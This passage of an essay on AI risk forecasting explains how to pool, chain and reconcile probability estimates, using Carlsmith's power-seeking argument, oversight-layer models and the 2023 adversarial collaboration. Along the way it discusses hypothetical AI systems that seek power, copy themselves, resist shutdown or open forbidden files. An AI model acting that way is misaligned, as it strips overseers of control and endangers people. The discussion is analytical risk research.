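Ana gave the announcement a probability of 38% and Chen gave it 26%, so her weight rises from 50% to 59%. The weighted average of their updated forecasts is 50%, the same as if we had averaged first. Changing the weights makes sense if we treat them as the probability that each person has the right model, since we would update those probabilities on evidence too. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) likewise argues that it can be reasonable for the order of learning and combining to matter when people have different priors, and proposes a weaker requirement that linear pooling can meet.

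A drawback of logarithmic pooling is that the result depends on how finely the organisers divide an event. Suppose Ana's 30% consists of 20% for a malicious attack and 10% for an accident, and Chen's 10% consists of 2% and 8%. Pooling their totals gives 18%, but pooling the three outcomes (attack, accident and no incident) and adding the first two gives 16%. Linear pooling gives 11% for an attack and 9% for an accident, which add up to the same 20% as pooling the totals.

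The only pooling formula that avoids both problems is the trivial one of adopting a single person's probabilities. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that the statistician Dennis Lindley and others have replied that these tests are misguided. A pooled forecast isn't any individual's belief, so we have no reason to expect it to behave like one. This reply is fair if the pooled number only summarises a panel, but less convincing if a government plans to treat the number as its own probability and update it as news comes in.

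Some forecasting organisers try to make up for the evidence that averaging leaves out by pushing the average away from 50%, which is called extremizing. *Aggregating forecasts* describes a version that takes the geometric mean of the odds and multiplies its logarithm by a factor fitted to past data, with a best value somewhere between 1.161 and 3.921. A factor of 2 squares the odds. For Ana and Chen, this turns 18% into 4.5%, although both had bad news. This matches the bottom row of the table of priors, because squaring the geometric mean of two people's odds is equivalent to merging their evidence with a prior of 50%. Extremizing may work well for questions where people start out near 50%, but for rare events it can move the forecast in the wrong direction.

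### Treating other people's forecasts as evidence

Ben could also treat Ana's and Chen's forecasts as evidence, like any other fact he learns. He would start with his own prior and ask how likely they were to give these forecasts if the incident is coming and if it isn't:

new odds = Ben's prior odds × P(Ana says 30% and Chen says 10%|A) / P(Ana says 30% and Chen says 10%|not A).

*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) calls a person who does this a "supra Bayesian", a term it takes from Lindley. This person can be a member of the group, an outsider or imaginary.

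This approach can account for the problems that the pooling formulas leave out. If Ben knows that Ana tends to overreact to reports, he might give her 30% forecast a likelihood ratio of only 4, rather than the 8 that she gave her report. If Chen's forecast still has a ratio of about 2.1 and is independent of hers, Ben's probability rises to 31%. If Ben suspects that they share a source, he can lower the combined ratio further.

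Ben needs two probabilities for every combination of forecasts he might hear. If ten people each round their forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points, there are about 26 billion combinations, so he would have to simplify drastically. His simplifications could be as questionable as a pooling formula. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart find conditions under which a supra-Bayesian would reach the same results as geometric pooling, but they call those conditions restrictive.

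### Averaging across suppositions

Ana's and Chen's forecasts are both about the actual world. A conditional forecast is about a world where some supposition holds, and that world may never exist. Averaging two conditional forecasts can produce a number that isn't the probability of anything either forecaster was asked about.

Suppose one forecaster gave only the earlier figure of 1% for a catastrophe if AI progress is slow, and another gave only the figure of 5% if it is rapid. The average is 3%. By the law of total probability, this would be the overall probability of a catastrophe if slow and rapid progress were equally likely and nothing else were possible. Using a plain average as the overall forecast makes that assumption implicitly, though neither forecaster stated it. With a 25% chance of rapid progress, as in the earlier example, the overall probability is 2%.

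The average is even harder to interpret when both suppositions could be true at once. Let B be "a company sells AI agents to hospitals" and C be "a government cuts its cybersecurity budget". Suppose that, of 100 possible futures, B is true in 50, C is true in 50, and both are true in 10. A serious incident happens in 5 of those 10 futures and in no others.

| Condition | Futures | Incidents | Probability |
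|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| C | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| B and C | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| B or C | 90 | 5 | 5.6% |
| None | 100 | 5 | 5% |

One forecaster says "10%, if B" and the other says "10%, if C". They seem to agree, and their average is 10%, but the probability of an incident is 50% if B and C are both true, 5.6% if at least one is, and 5% overall. To derive any of these numbers from their forecasts, we would need to know how likely B and C are and how they overlap. The same problem arises when a website collects risk estimates and averages one that assumes "if AGI arrives by 2035" with one that assumes "if governments don't intervene".

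### Multiplying along a chain

Another way to combine conditional forecasts is to arrange them in a sequence in which each step assumes all the earlier ones. The multiplication axiom then gives the probability that every step happens:

P(S₁ & S₂ & S₃|K) = P(S₁|K) × P(S₂|S₁ & K) × P(S₃|S₁ & S₂ & K).

In a well-known example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, divides one route to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. The AI systems it covers can make plans, understand what gaining power over people would involve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.

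| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
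| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Both figures predate ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but people still make estimates this way.

He acknowledged that the number was unstable, since the product ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he entered low and high values for the steps. He also warned that a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, so the product is a lower bound even for this type of risk. He thought one or two extra percentage points might cover the difference. Another concern was that people may hesitate to give any step a very high probability, in which case adding steps lowers the result for no good reason. To check this, he rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think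 this settled the matter, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

He also noted that it is hard to imagine learning that the earlier steps are true, and to adjust the later ones enough. We can see how much this matters with an invented example. Four safeguards stand between us and a disaster. We don't know whether AI is hard to control, in which case each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, or easy to control, in which case each has a 10% chance. Both possibilities are equally likely, and once we know which is true, the safeguards fail independently. Each safeguard taken alone has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying 50% by itself four times gives about 6%. But the chance that all four fail is really

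(0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) / 2 ≈ 33%.

If the first safeguard fails, that is strong evidence that AI is hard to control, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 50% to 82%. The chance is 89% for the third if the first two fail, and 90% for the fourth if the first three fail. We can still multiply the probabilities, but we have to use these figures instead of 50% for the later safeguards.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, finds a different kind of dependence in a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. In their model, humanity survives if any of four layers of protection works. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity could ban the research, AI could have goals that don't lead it to destroy us (alignment), or people could detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed,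 the probability of destruction is 6.25%.

Grossi objects that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Oversight is needed only after alignment has failed, when these methods are no longer available. If they make up half of oversight's 50% chance of success, only 25% is left, and the probability of destruction rises to 9.4%, an increase of half (Grossi puts it at roughly a third). Grossi also tries splitting the 50% equally between methods that need aligned AI, methods that amount to a research ban, and all others. Once alignment and the ban have failed, only the last third is left, and the probability of destruction is 10.4%.

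The dependence is a real problem, but these numbers come from spreading probability evenly over possibilities we know nothing about, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial. We could just as well spread it over the oversight methods that remain after alignment has failed, which would give oversight a 50% chance of failing again and return the total to 6.25%. Grossi's own example shows how much the result depends on the way we count layers. If we add a fifth layer for survival stories nobody has thought of and give it a 50% chance of failing, the probability of destruction falls to 3.1%. If we then discover that this layer consists of four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, it falls to 0.39%.

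### Chains with steps from different people

The multiplication axiom requires the same background information K in every factor. If we ask a different specialist about each step and multiply their answers, and the specialists have different background information, the product may not be the probability of the event given anyone's background information.

Suppose Mia and Noor both forecast that rapid AI progress will happen and lead to a catastrophe:

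| | Rapid progress | Catastrophe, if progress is rapid | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Noor | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Mia's first step, Noor's second | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Noor's first step, Mia's second | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Average of each step | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Mia and Noor agree on 8%, but multiplying one's estimate for the first step by the other's for the second gives 32% or 2%, and averaging their estimates for each step before multiplying gives 12.5%. Mia expects rapid progress to come from more of the same methods, which engineers already understand fairly well. Noor thinks it would take an unexpected breakthrough, which she expects to be hard to control. Her 40% and 20% should stay together because both follow from the same view of how progress would happen.

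As with panel medians, we should multiply within each person's answers first and combine the products afterwards. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two*, propose the opposite order. They suggest that a group should first combine its probabilities for the basic events, then use those to constrain its probabilities for events that depend on them. A group that wants its conclusion to follow from its stated reasons might prefer this order, but the conclusion can then differ from a number on which all its members agree.

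Using a different specialist for each step works under one condition. Suppose an engineer forecasts rapid progress using an unpublished report E, and a security expert who hasn't read E forecasts a catastrophe if progress is rapid. To multiply these, we need the second forecast to be the same with E as without it:

P(catastrophe|rapid progress & K & E) = P(catastrophe|rapid progress & K).

This is plausible if E is about the price of computer chips, but implausible if E shows that AI systems have begun to rewrite their own code, because that could make a catastrophe more likely even given rapid progress. The security expert would then have to read the report before giving the second number.

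### Using outcomes to correct the forecasters

When two forecasters make predictions about many similar cases, we don't need to know what evidence they have or how it overlaps. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show how to use the outcomes to bring their predictions together. The method has four steps:

1. Find all the cases in which the two predictions differ by more than some tolerance, such as five percentage points.
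2. Divide these into the cases where the first forecaster is higher and the cases where the second is higher, and take the larger group.
3. Count how often the event happened in that group. The forecasters' average predictions for the group differ by more than five points, so at least one of them must be more than 2.5 points away from the actual frequency.
4. Shift that forecaster's predictions for the group until their average matches the frequency. Then start again.

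Each correction lowers the forecaster's average Brier score by the square of the shift times the share of cases in the group. A Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process must stop, and it stops only when the two forecasters nearly agree on nearly all cases.

We can apply this to Ben's and Dina's forecasts for the 1,000 situations. In the 100 situations with an alarming report, Ben said 5% and Dina said 30%, a difference of 25 points. Thirty of these situations led to an incident, which matches Dina's forecasts, so we raise Ben's to 30%. This lowers his average Brier score by 0.25² × 0.1, or about 0.006. With a tolerance of two points, we would also lower his other 900 forecasts to 2.2%, which would give him the same forecasts and score as Dina.

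Ben was calibrated overall, and he couldn't have found his error alone because he had no way to tell which 100 situations were different. He could identify them using Dina's forecasts. He can do this without reading the reports, but he needs to see her forecasts, and they must both accept the same record of outcomes.

The method guarantees that forecasters will agree, but not that their forecasts will be true. Roth and colleagues imagine a world in which the chance of rain is 50% every day, and another in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so that each day's chance is either 0% or 100%. No one could tell the two worlds apart from records of past weather. Two forecasters who both say 50% every day already agree, so the method would not change their forecasts, even if a better forecast is possible. Forecasters who use the method may also still disagree about a small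 share of cases. Roth and colleagues suggest that if the models disagree about 1% of people, an institution could afford to have a panel of experts look at each of those people individually.

The method also needs a lot of data. In an example from Roth and Tolbert's *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (2025), it takes roughly 34,000 cases to get two fairly accurate models to agree to within five points in 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. An insurance company or a hospital can easily collect that many. So could a company that runs AI agents and wants to compare two systems that predict which sessions will end with an agent opening a file it shouldn't.

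Event A is a single case, so the frequency of the incident in 2027 will be either 0% or 100%. Neither figure would show whether 5% or 30% was the better forecast. Roth and Tolbert say that their method doesn't solve the problem of choosing a probability for one individual case, and after human extinction no forecaster would be left to make the correction.

The method's guarantee covers only cases drawn from the same distribution as the data, so Ana and Ben may not improve their forecasts of large AI incidents by using it on thousands of minor ones. Sessions in which an agent opens the wrong file may have little in common with an intrusion that costs $100 million, and next year's agents may behave differently from those in the data.

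## Whether sharing evidence ends the disagreement

Ana could show Ben her report. If they share a prior, he must then raise his forecast to 30%. If he raises it only to 8%, different evidence was only part of the reason they disagreed. By a theorem of Robert Aumann's, people with a common prior may not need to show each other their evidence to reach agreement.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann, a mathematician known for his work in game theory, proved in 1976 that two people must give an event the same probability if three conditions hold:

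1. They have a common prior.
2. Each of them updates by Bayes' rule on whatever they learn.
3. Their present probabilities are common knowledge. Each knows both numbers, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows *that*, and so on without end.

Two people can know each other's estimates without those estimates being common knowledge. Suppose four situations are equally likely, and an incident follows in situations 1 and 4. Lena and Omar each have a source that rules out some of the situations.

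| Situation | Incident? | Omar's source leaves | Lena's source leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | No | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | No | 3 or 4 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 or 4 | 4 |

In situation 1, Omar's probability is 50% and Lena's is 33%. Each can work out the other's number, because Omar is at 50% in every situation and Lena is at 33% in both situations that Omar considers possible. But Lena can't rule out situation 3, and in situation 3 Omar couldn't rule out situation 4, where Lena would be at 100%. So Lena doesn't know that Omar knows her number, and their probabilities can differ without contradicting the theorem.

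The proof uses M, the smallest set of situations that includes the real one and is public, meaning that whichever situation in M is real, both people know it is in M. M therefore consists of whole groups of situations that Lena can't tell apart, and also of whole groups that Omar can't tell apart. If Lena's number q is common knowledge, it must be the same in each of her groups in M. By the law of total probability, P(A|M) is a weighted average of her numbers for those groups, so it equals q. The same reasoning for Omar's number r gives P(A|M) = r. Because Lena and Omar share a prior, P(A|M) has the same value for both of them, so q = r.

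In the example, M contains all four situations and P(A|M) is 50%. Omar's number is 50% in every situation. Lena's numbers also average 50%, but her number is 33% in three situations and 100% in the fourth, so it isn't common knowledge.

John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how two people in this position can reach agreement just by stating their probabilities in turn:

1. Omar says 50%. He would say this in any situation, so Lena learns nothing.
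2. Lena says 33%. This publicly rules out situation 4, where she would have said 100%.
3. Omar says 50% again. In situation 3 he would now have said 0%, so Lena can rule that out too.
4. Lena says 50%.

Omar said the same thing twice, but Lena learned something new the second time. If the number of possible situations is finite, such a dialogue has to end, because each round either rules out a possibility or leaves both forecasts common knowledge, and then they are equal by Aumann's theorem. The forecasts can move very erratically before that. Polemarchakis has since shown that any two finite sequences of forecasts could come from a dialogue like this if they have the same length and end on the same number. Strange jumps are therefore no evidence against a common prior, but open disagreement that never ends is evidence against one.

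Two people can agree on a forecast without either having all the evidence. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, each person sees a different one, and both forecast whether the coins match. Both say 50%, and they could repeat their forecasts to each other forever without learning anything. If they showed each other the coins, both would change their forecast to 0% or 100%.

Forecasts must still be close if the conditions fail only slightly. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed this with a weaker kind of shared belief in place of common knowledge, and Ziv Hellman showed it with two priors that are close by a formal measure in place of a common prior. If two people talk for weeks and remain far apart, at least one of the conditions must fail badly.

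### Doubts about the common prior

The common prior is the condition that people question most. Its defenders argue that a difference in belief needs a reason, and that two people who had received exactly the same information all their lives would have no reason to differ.

A subjective Bayesian would say that a forecaster's prior needs no justification, because coherence permits many priors. The two onlookers who saw a stranger toss three heads had the same evidence from the tosses but ended at 80% and 33%. We could explain the gap by saying that they had different experiences of strangers beforehand. But if we keep explaining differences by earlier evidence, we eventually reach a prior that someone held before learning anything, and no forecaster has ever been in that position.

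The defenders have a better case if evidence supports claims to exact degrees. Then there is one correct prior, and perfect reasoners would share it. But Ana and Ben aren't perfect reasoners, so they could still lack a common prior because one of them misjudges what the public record supports.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups in which any one member can act alone, also calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. It adds that the obstacles to sharing data can also stop people from sharing their honest probabilities, so those probabilities may not become common knowledge. For example, a company that forbids Ana to publish her report may well forbid her to publish her 30% forecast.

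### Eight weeks of argument

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who disagreed about AI spent four months exchanging forecasts and arguments, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views.

The following year, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format, an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defines narrowly as extinction or a collapse that lasts a million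 years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The organisers had also chosen people with strongly opposed views, and people with extreme answers tend to move a little towards the middle when asked again, whether or not they have heard a good argument.

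The two groups seem to have understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned participants' position left out the first point those participants made when summarising it themselves. That point was that humanity survives only if many things go right, some of them unlikely.

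The omission matters because the groups also disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The concerned participants gave them more weight, while the sceptics doubted that they are useful for forecasting. Another reader thought this was a side effect of the topic, since anyone who predicts a break with history has more to explain. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. That is a fair warning to the concerned group, but if survival depends on many things going right, the sceptics' 0.12% also rests on a long chain of steps and deserves the same suspicion.

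The groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They gave a 30% and 40% chance, respectively, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. They differed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median answers of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned.

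Different priors would explain why talking achieved so little. If two people agree on the likelihood ratio of every piece of evidence, each piece multiplies both their odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds never changes. At the end of the project, the median forecast was 20% for the concerned and 0.12% for the sceptics, or odds of about 1 to 4 and 1 to 832, which differ by a factor of about 208. Suppose both groups then saw evidence that they agreed was 100 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The concerned would rise to 96% and the sceptics to 11%, and the gap between them would grow from 20 percentage points to 85.

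Disagreement also persists in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said their beliefs had changed to some degree, 24% said they hadn't changed, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, for example that they now knew when each side's intuition holds. These scholars can often run an experiment together, whereas the AI forecasters have to wait to see what happens.

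### Cruxes and the value of information

Rosenberg and colleagues couldn't run an experiment, so they asked the participants to look for cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. To rate a crux C for an outcome U, a forecaster gives three probabilities: P(C), P(U|C) and P(U|not C). The "value of information" is how much the forecaster expects the answer to change their view of U. It is low for an event that would change their view a lot but almost certainly won't happen.

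We can calculate it with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. The value of information is the amount by which a forecaster expects their entropy to fall:

H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))].

An oracle who told us whether U will happen would remove all the uncertainty, so the oracle's answer is worth H(P(U)). Dividing by this gives a crux's value as a percentage of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of what a fairly good crux looks like:

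| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of U now | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of C | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of U if C happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Probability of U if C doesn't happen | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Value, as a share of the oracle's answer | about 5% | about 9% |

At least half of the participants in each group had a crux at least 5–10% as valuable as the oracle's answer. But the two groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects, though widely discussed, were not strong cruxes for either group.

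One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations rather than theory, while a negative one would reassure the concerned, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Even so, learning the answer should shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

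The gap shrinks so little because of the martingale condition, under which a person's expected forecast after hearing an answer equals their current forecast. If two people give C the same probability, the expected gap between them therefore can't shrink, whatever each would conclude from the answer. They can expect to move closer only if they disagree about how likely C is. Suppose both think the risk is 30% if C happens and 1% if it doesn't, but one gives C a probability of 80% and the other 5%. Their forecasts are 24.2% and about 2.5%, and learning whether C happens will remove the gap completely.

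The institute suggests that no single question is likely to close a large gap, because if one could, the two sides would already disagree less. The example shows that this isn't always true, since people can disagree sharply about one coming event. The 5% figure is therefore a finding about these particular participants. As far as their questions could measure, they largely agreed about what would happen by 2030 but disagreed about what would follow from it.

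Another highly informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier reason is that a change of mind among trusted peers would mean surprising new information had come to light. In Aumann's model, an opponent's forecast carries information in the same way.

Better questions might still exist, and *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tests a way of finding them. It draws on interviews with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that would change this number a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had already happened. The result is a tree in which each branch leads to a new forecast.

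The researchers turned these events into 75 precise forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters rated how informative they were. The researchers then compared 13 of these interview questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions with an answer by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average.

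| Question | Share of the oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's assets, votes or freedom of movement | 3.55% |
| Deep learning earns a very large revenue | 1.68% |
| Best question from the popular platforms | 0.28% |

Careful interviews evidently produce better questions, but even the best question was worth only about 6% of the oracle's answer. The ratings come from just eight people, most of them sceptical about AI risk, who had to make some of these difficult forecasts very quickly. The ratings also depend on how people say they would react. A sceptic who expects to go from 1% to 3% after a disaster might panic and go to 30%, or explain the disaster away and stay at 1%. Nobody can check how people would really react until the questions start to resolve.

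### Evidence that people can't put into words

Someone who believes in a common prior could object that the 2023 participants never shared all their evidence. Eight weeks is enough time to exchange arguments, but not to pass on ten years of experience training AI systems or a superforecaster's sense of how often dramatic predictions fail. The institute lists worldviews that are hard to put into words among the possible explanations for the disagreement.

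Tacit evidence alone can't explain why the sceptics barely changed their forecasts after hearing those of eleven concerned participants. A forecast can stand in for the evidence behind it if the listener shares the forecaster's prior and trusts her reasoning. The sceptics must therefore also have had different priors, or doubted that the others had drawn the right conclusions from their experience.

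Such doubts can be reasonable. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community recommended the concerned experts. If these eleven people formed their views partly by reading and talking to each other, their agreement was much weaker evidence than eleven independent judgements. The concerned group could likewise doubt the superforecasters' judgement, because their training and record come mostly from questions about a world that changes slowly.

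In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions from what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and 2026. They also extracted the premises behind each conclusion, including those the speaker needed but never stated, and sorted them into claims about present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. About 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left unstated only 9% of the factual premises and 5% of the forecasts, compared with 32% of the causal claims, 40% of the definitions and 43% of the values.

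So speakers leave out assumptions about how the world works more often than they leave out news. They may still be relying on tacit evidence, such as an engineer's feeling that a system is behaving oddly. The language models wouldn't have revealed that, because they could fill in a missing premise only if the rest of the argument implied it.

### Disagreement about causes

Koçak and colleagues then compared optimists with pessimists. They examined 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. In each of these pairs, they looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all their other differences. If people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise, the two columns below would be the same.

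| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 5% | about 4% |

Yampolskiy argues that nobody can control a superintelligent AI forever. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks people exaggerate the danger. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree on the present state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one.

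These results agree with what happened in 2023. If two people disagree about causes, they have different values for P(U|C), and more evidence about whether C is true won't settle that. The method is limited because most of these speakers never met, and those who didn't couldn't clarify or concede points to each other. Language models also judged which claims were in conflict, although two human reviewers who checked 200 of the extracted arguments had no reservations about 196.

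*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off. Others see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group was less familiar with AI safety research. Across both groups, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

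Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical because they don't know AI safety research, not because they reject it. If so, sharing evidence should help. Experts who knew about instrumental convergence did tend to reject the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only 0.23. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

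The survey included a more direct test. Each respondent rated the same statements before and after reading one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Their answers did not change significantly. But only 87 people remained after this stage, about 22 per passage, so the test could have missed a moderate effect, and five minutes of reading is a weak treatment. The 2023 sceptics are better evidence against Field's suggestion, because they spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could explain the concerned group's arguments, but still didn't accept them.

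### When the evidence fits both sides

In 2026 a critic of precise p(doom) figures offered a more radical explanation, that present evidence can't settle the matter even for perfect reasoners. The critic compares AI with an asteroid, whose risk astronomers can estimate before any impact because they agree on how orbits work. Each new observation changes the probability of an impact, and astronomers end up with nearly the same number whatever they believed at first. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism itself.

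In this argument, a person's framework acts as a language in which some theories are short and others are long. A common way to set priors is to halve a theory's probability for each extra binary digit needed to describe it, so a theory that takes ten more digits than another starts out about a thousand times less probable. "AI pursues the wrong goal and kills us" is short in a framework built around misaligned goals, while "Institutions adapt and keep AI in check" is short in one built around social institutions.

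Suppose one theory makes a catastrophe 60% likely and another makes it 1% likely. Someone whose framework favours the first theory by 9 to 1 forecasts a 54% chance of catastrophe, while someone whose framework favours the second by 9 to 1 forecasts 7%. If both theories predict everything we have seen so far equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and sharing that evidence changes neither forecast. Another year without a catastrophe doesn't change them either, because both theories predicted that equally well too.

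Some evidence might push two forecasters further apart. If a new AI model finds thousands of security flaws, one may see a dangerous weapon and the other a way to repair the flaws before criminals find them. The critic still doesn't consider all forecasts equally good, because theories can be translated from one framework into another, and the amount of information needed for the translation limits how far apart two forecasts can be.

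One reader objected that the world is full of relevant evidence. People who argue about AI catastrophe constantly cite facts about algorithms, economics and politics, and their opponents reply with other facts. The reader thought a perfect reasoner could surely use these facts to work out who is right. The critic answered that even a lot of data can't settle the disagreement if both theories fit all of it.

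That answer assumes that the theories fit all the evidence equally well, which the critic needs to show. Theories rarely do, and small differences add up. If each month's news were 1.1 times as likely under the dangerous theory, five years of independent news would give a likelihood ratio of about 300. The person at 7% would then be at 58%, and the other at 60%. The 2022 tournament also shows that people with different views of AI can make measurably different predictions about near events.

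But those predictions were about how fast AI would improve, and the groups in the 2023 project already agreed that very capable AI was likely this century. Evidence about the speed of progress does little to settle whether such AI would destroy us. The critic's argument is therefore strongest for the last step of an extinction forecast. It is weak for an event like A, because smaller intrusions by AI agents happen and leave records, from which we can learn something about larger ones.

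As a remedy, the critic suggests that rival camps agree in advance on an observable event that would have to happen before a catastrophe, and on which way it should move their forecasts. The METR question comes close, because both groups said beforehand how they would react to each answer. But its expected effect was small, so much of the disagreement could remain even after people agree on such a test.

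### Language models that agree

Human forecasters remain far apart, but AI models give very similar answers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers had answered the same question with the same wording.

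| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Part of this contrast arises because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which removes some random variation, while each researcher answered once. Judging by how much the models' answers varied between runs, single answers from the models would have spread roughly 25% wider. Their spread would still be only about a quarter of the researchers'.

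Shared training data is a likely cause of the agreement. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which includes published estimates of this risk and probably the survey question. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. The answers have also become more alike, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. Similar methods of alignment training could also cause agreement.

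Copying a published average doesn't fully explain the models' estimates. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. This may be because more capable models have more information about what AI can do, or because they have absorbed more writing by people who worry about AI. Kauk's data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates.

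If the 241 answers were independent, we could treat their agreement as strong evidence. But if the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then averaging N models is only as good as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 241 models are worth about ten independent forecasters, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth two. The narrow spread doesn't tell us what the correlation is, because an error that all the models share moves every answer by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. The models could all be far too high or far too low.

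Kauk proposes testing whether models would still give such estimates if developers withheld the published ones from their training data. If the models did, we could rule out simple copying. We still couldn't treat their answers as 241 independent estimates, because the models would have learned from the same books, articles and arguments about AI.

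## Forecasts that assume a response to the risk

Anyone who forecasts an AI incident has to guess what companies and governments will do about the danger, and that guess usually disappears into the final number. Suppose Ben thinks there is an 80% chance that AI companies will have strong safeguards in 2027 and a 20% chance that they will have none. He puts the risk of the incident at 1% with safeguards and 21% without. His forecast is then

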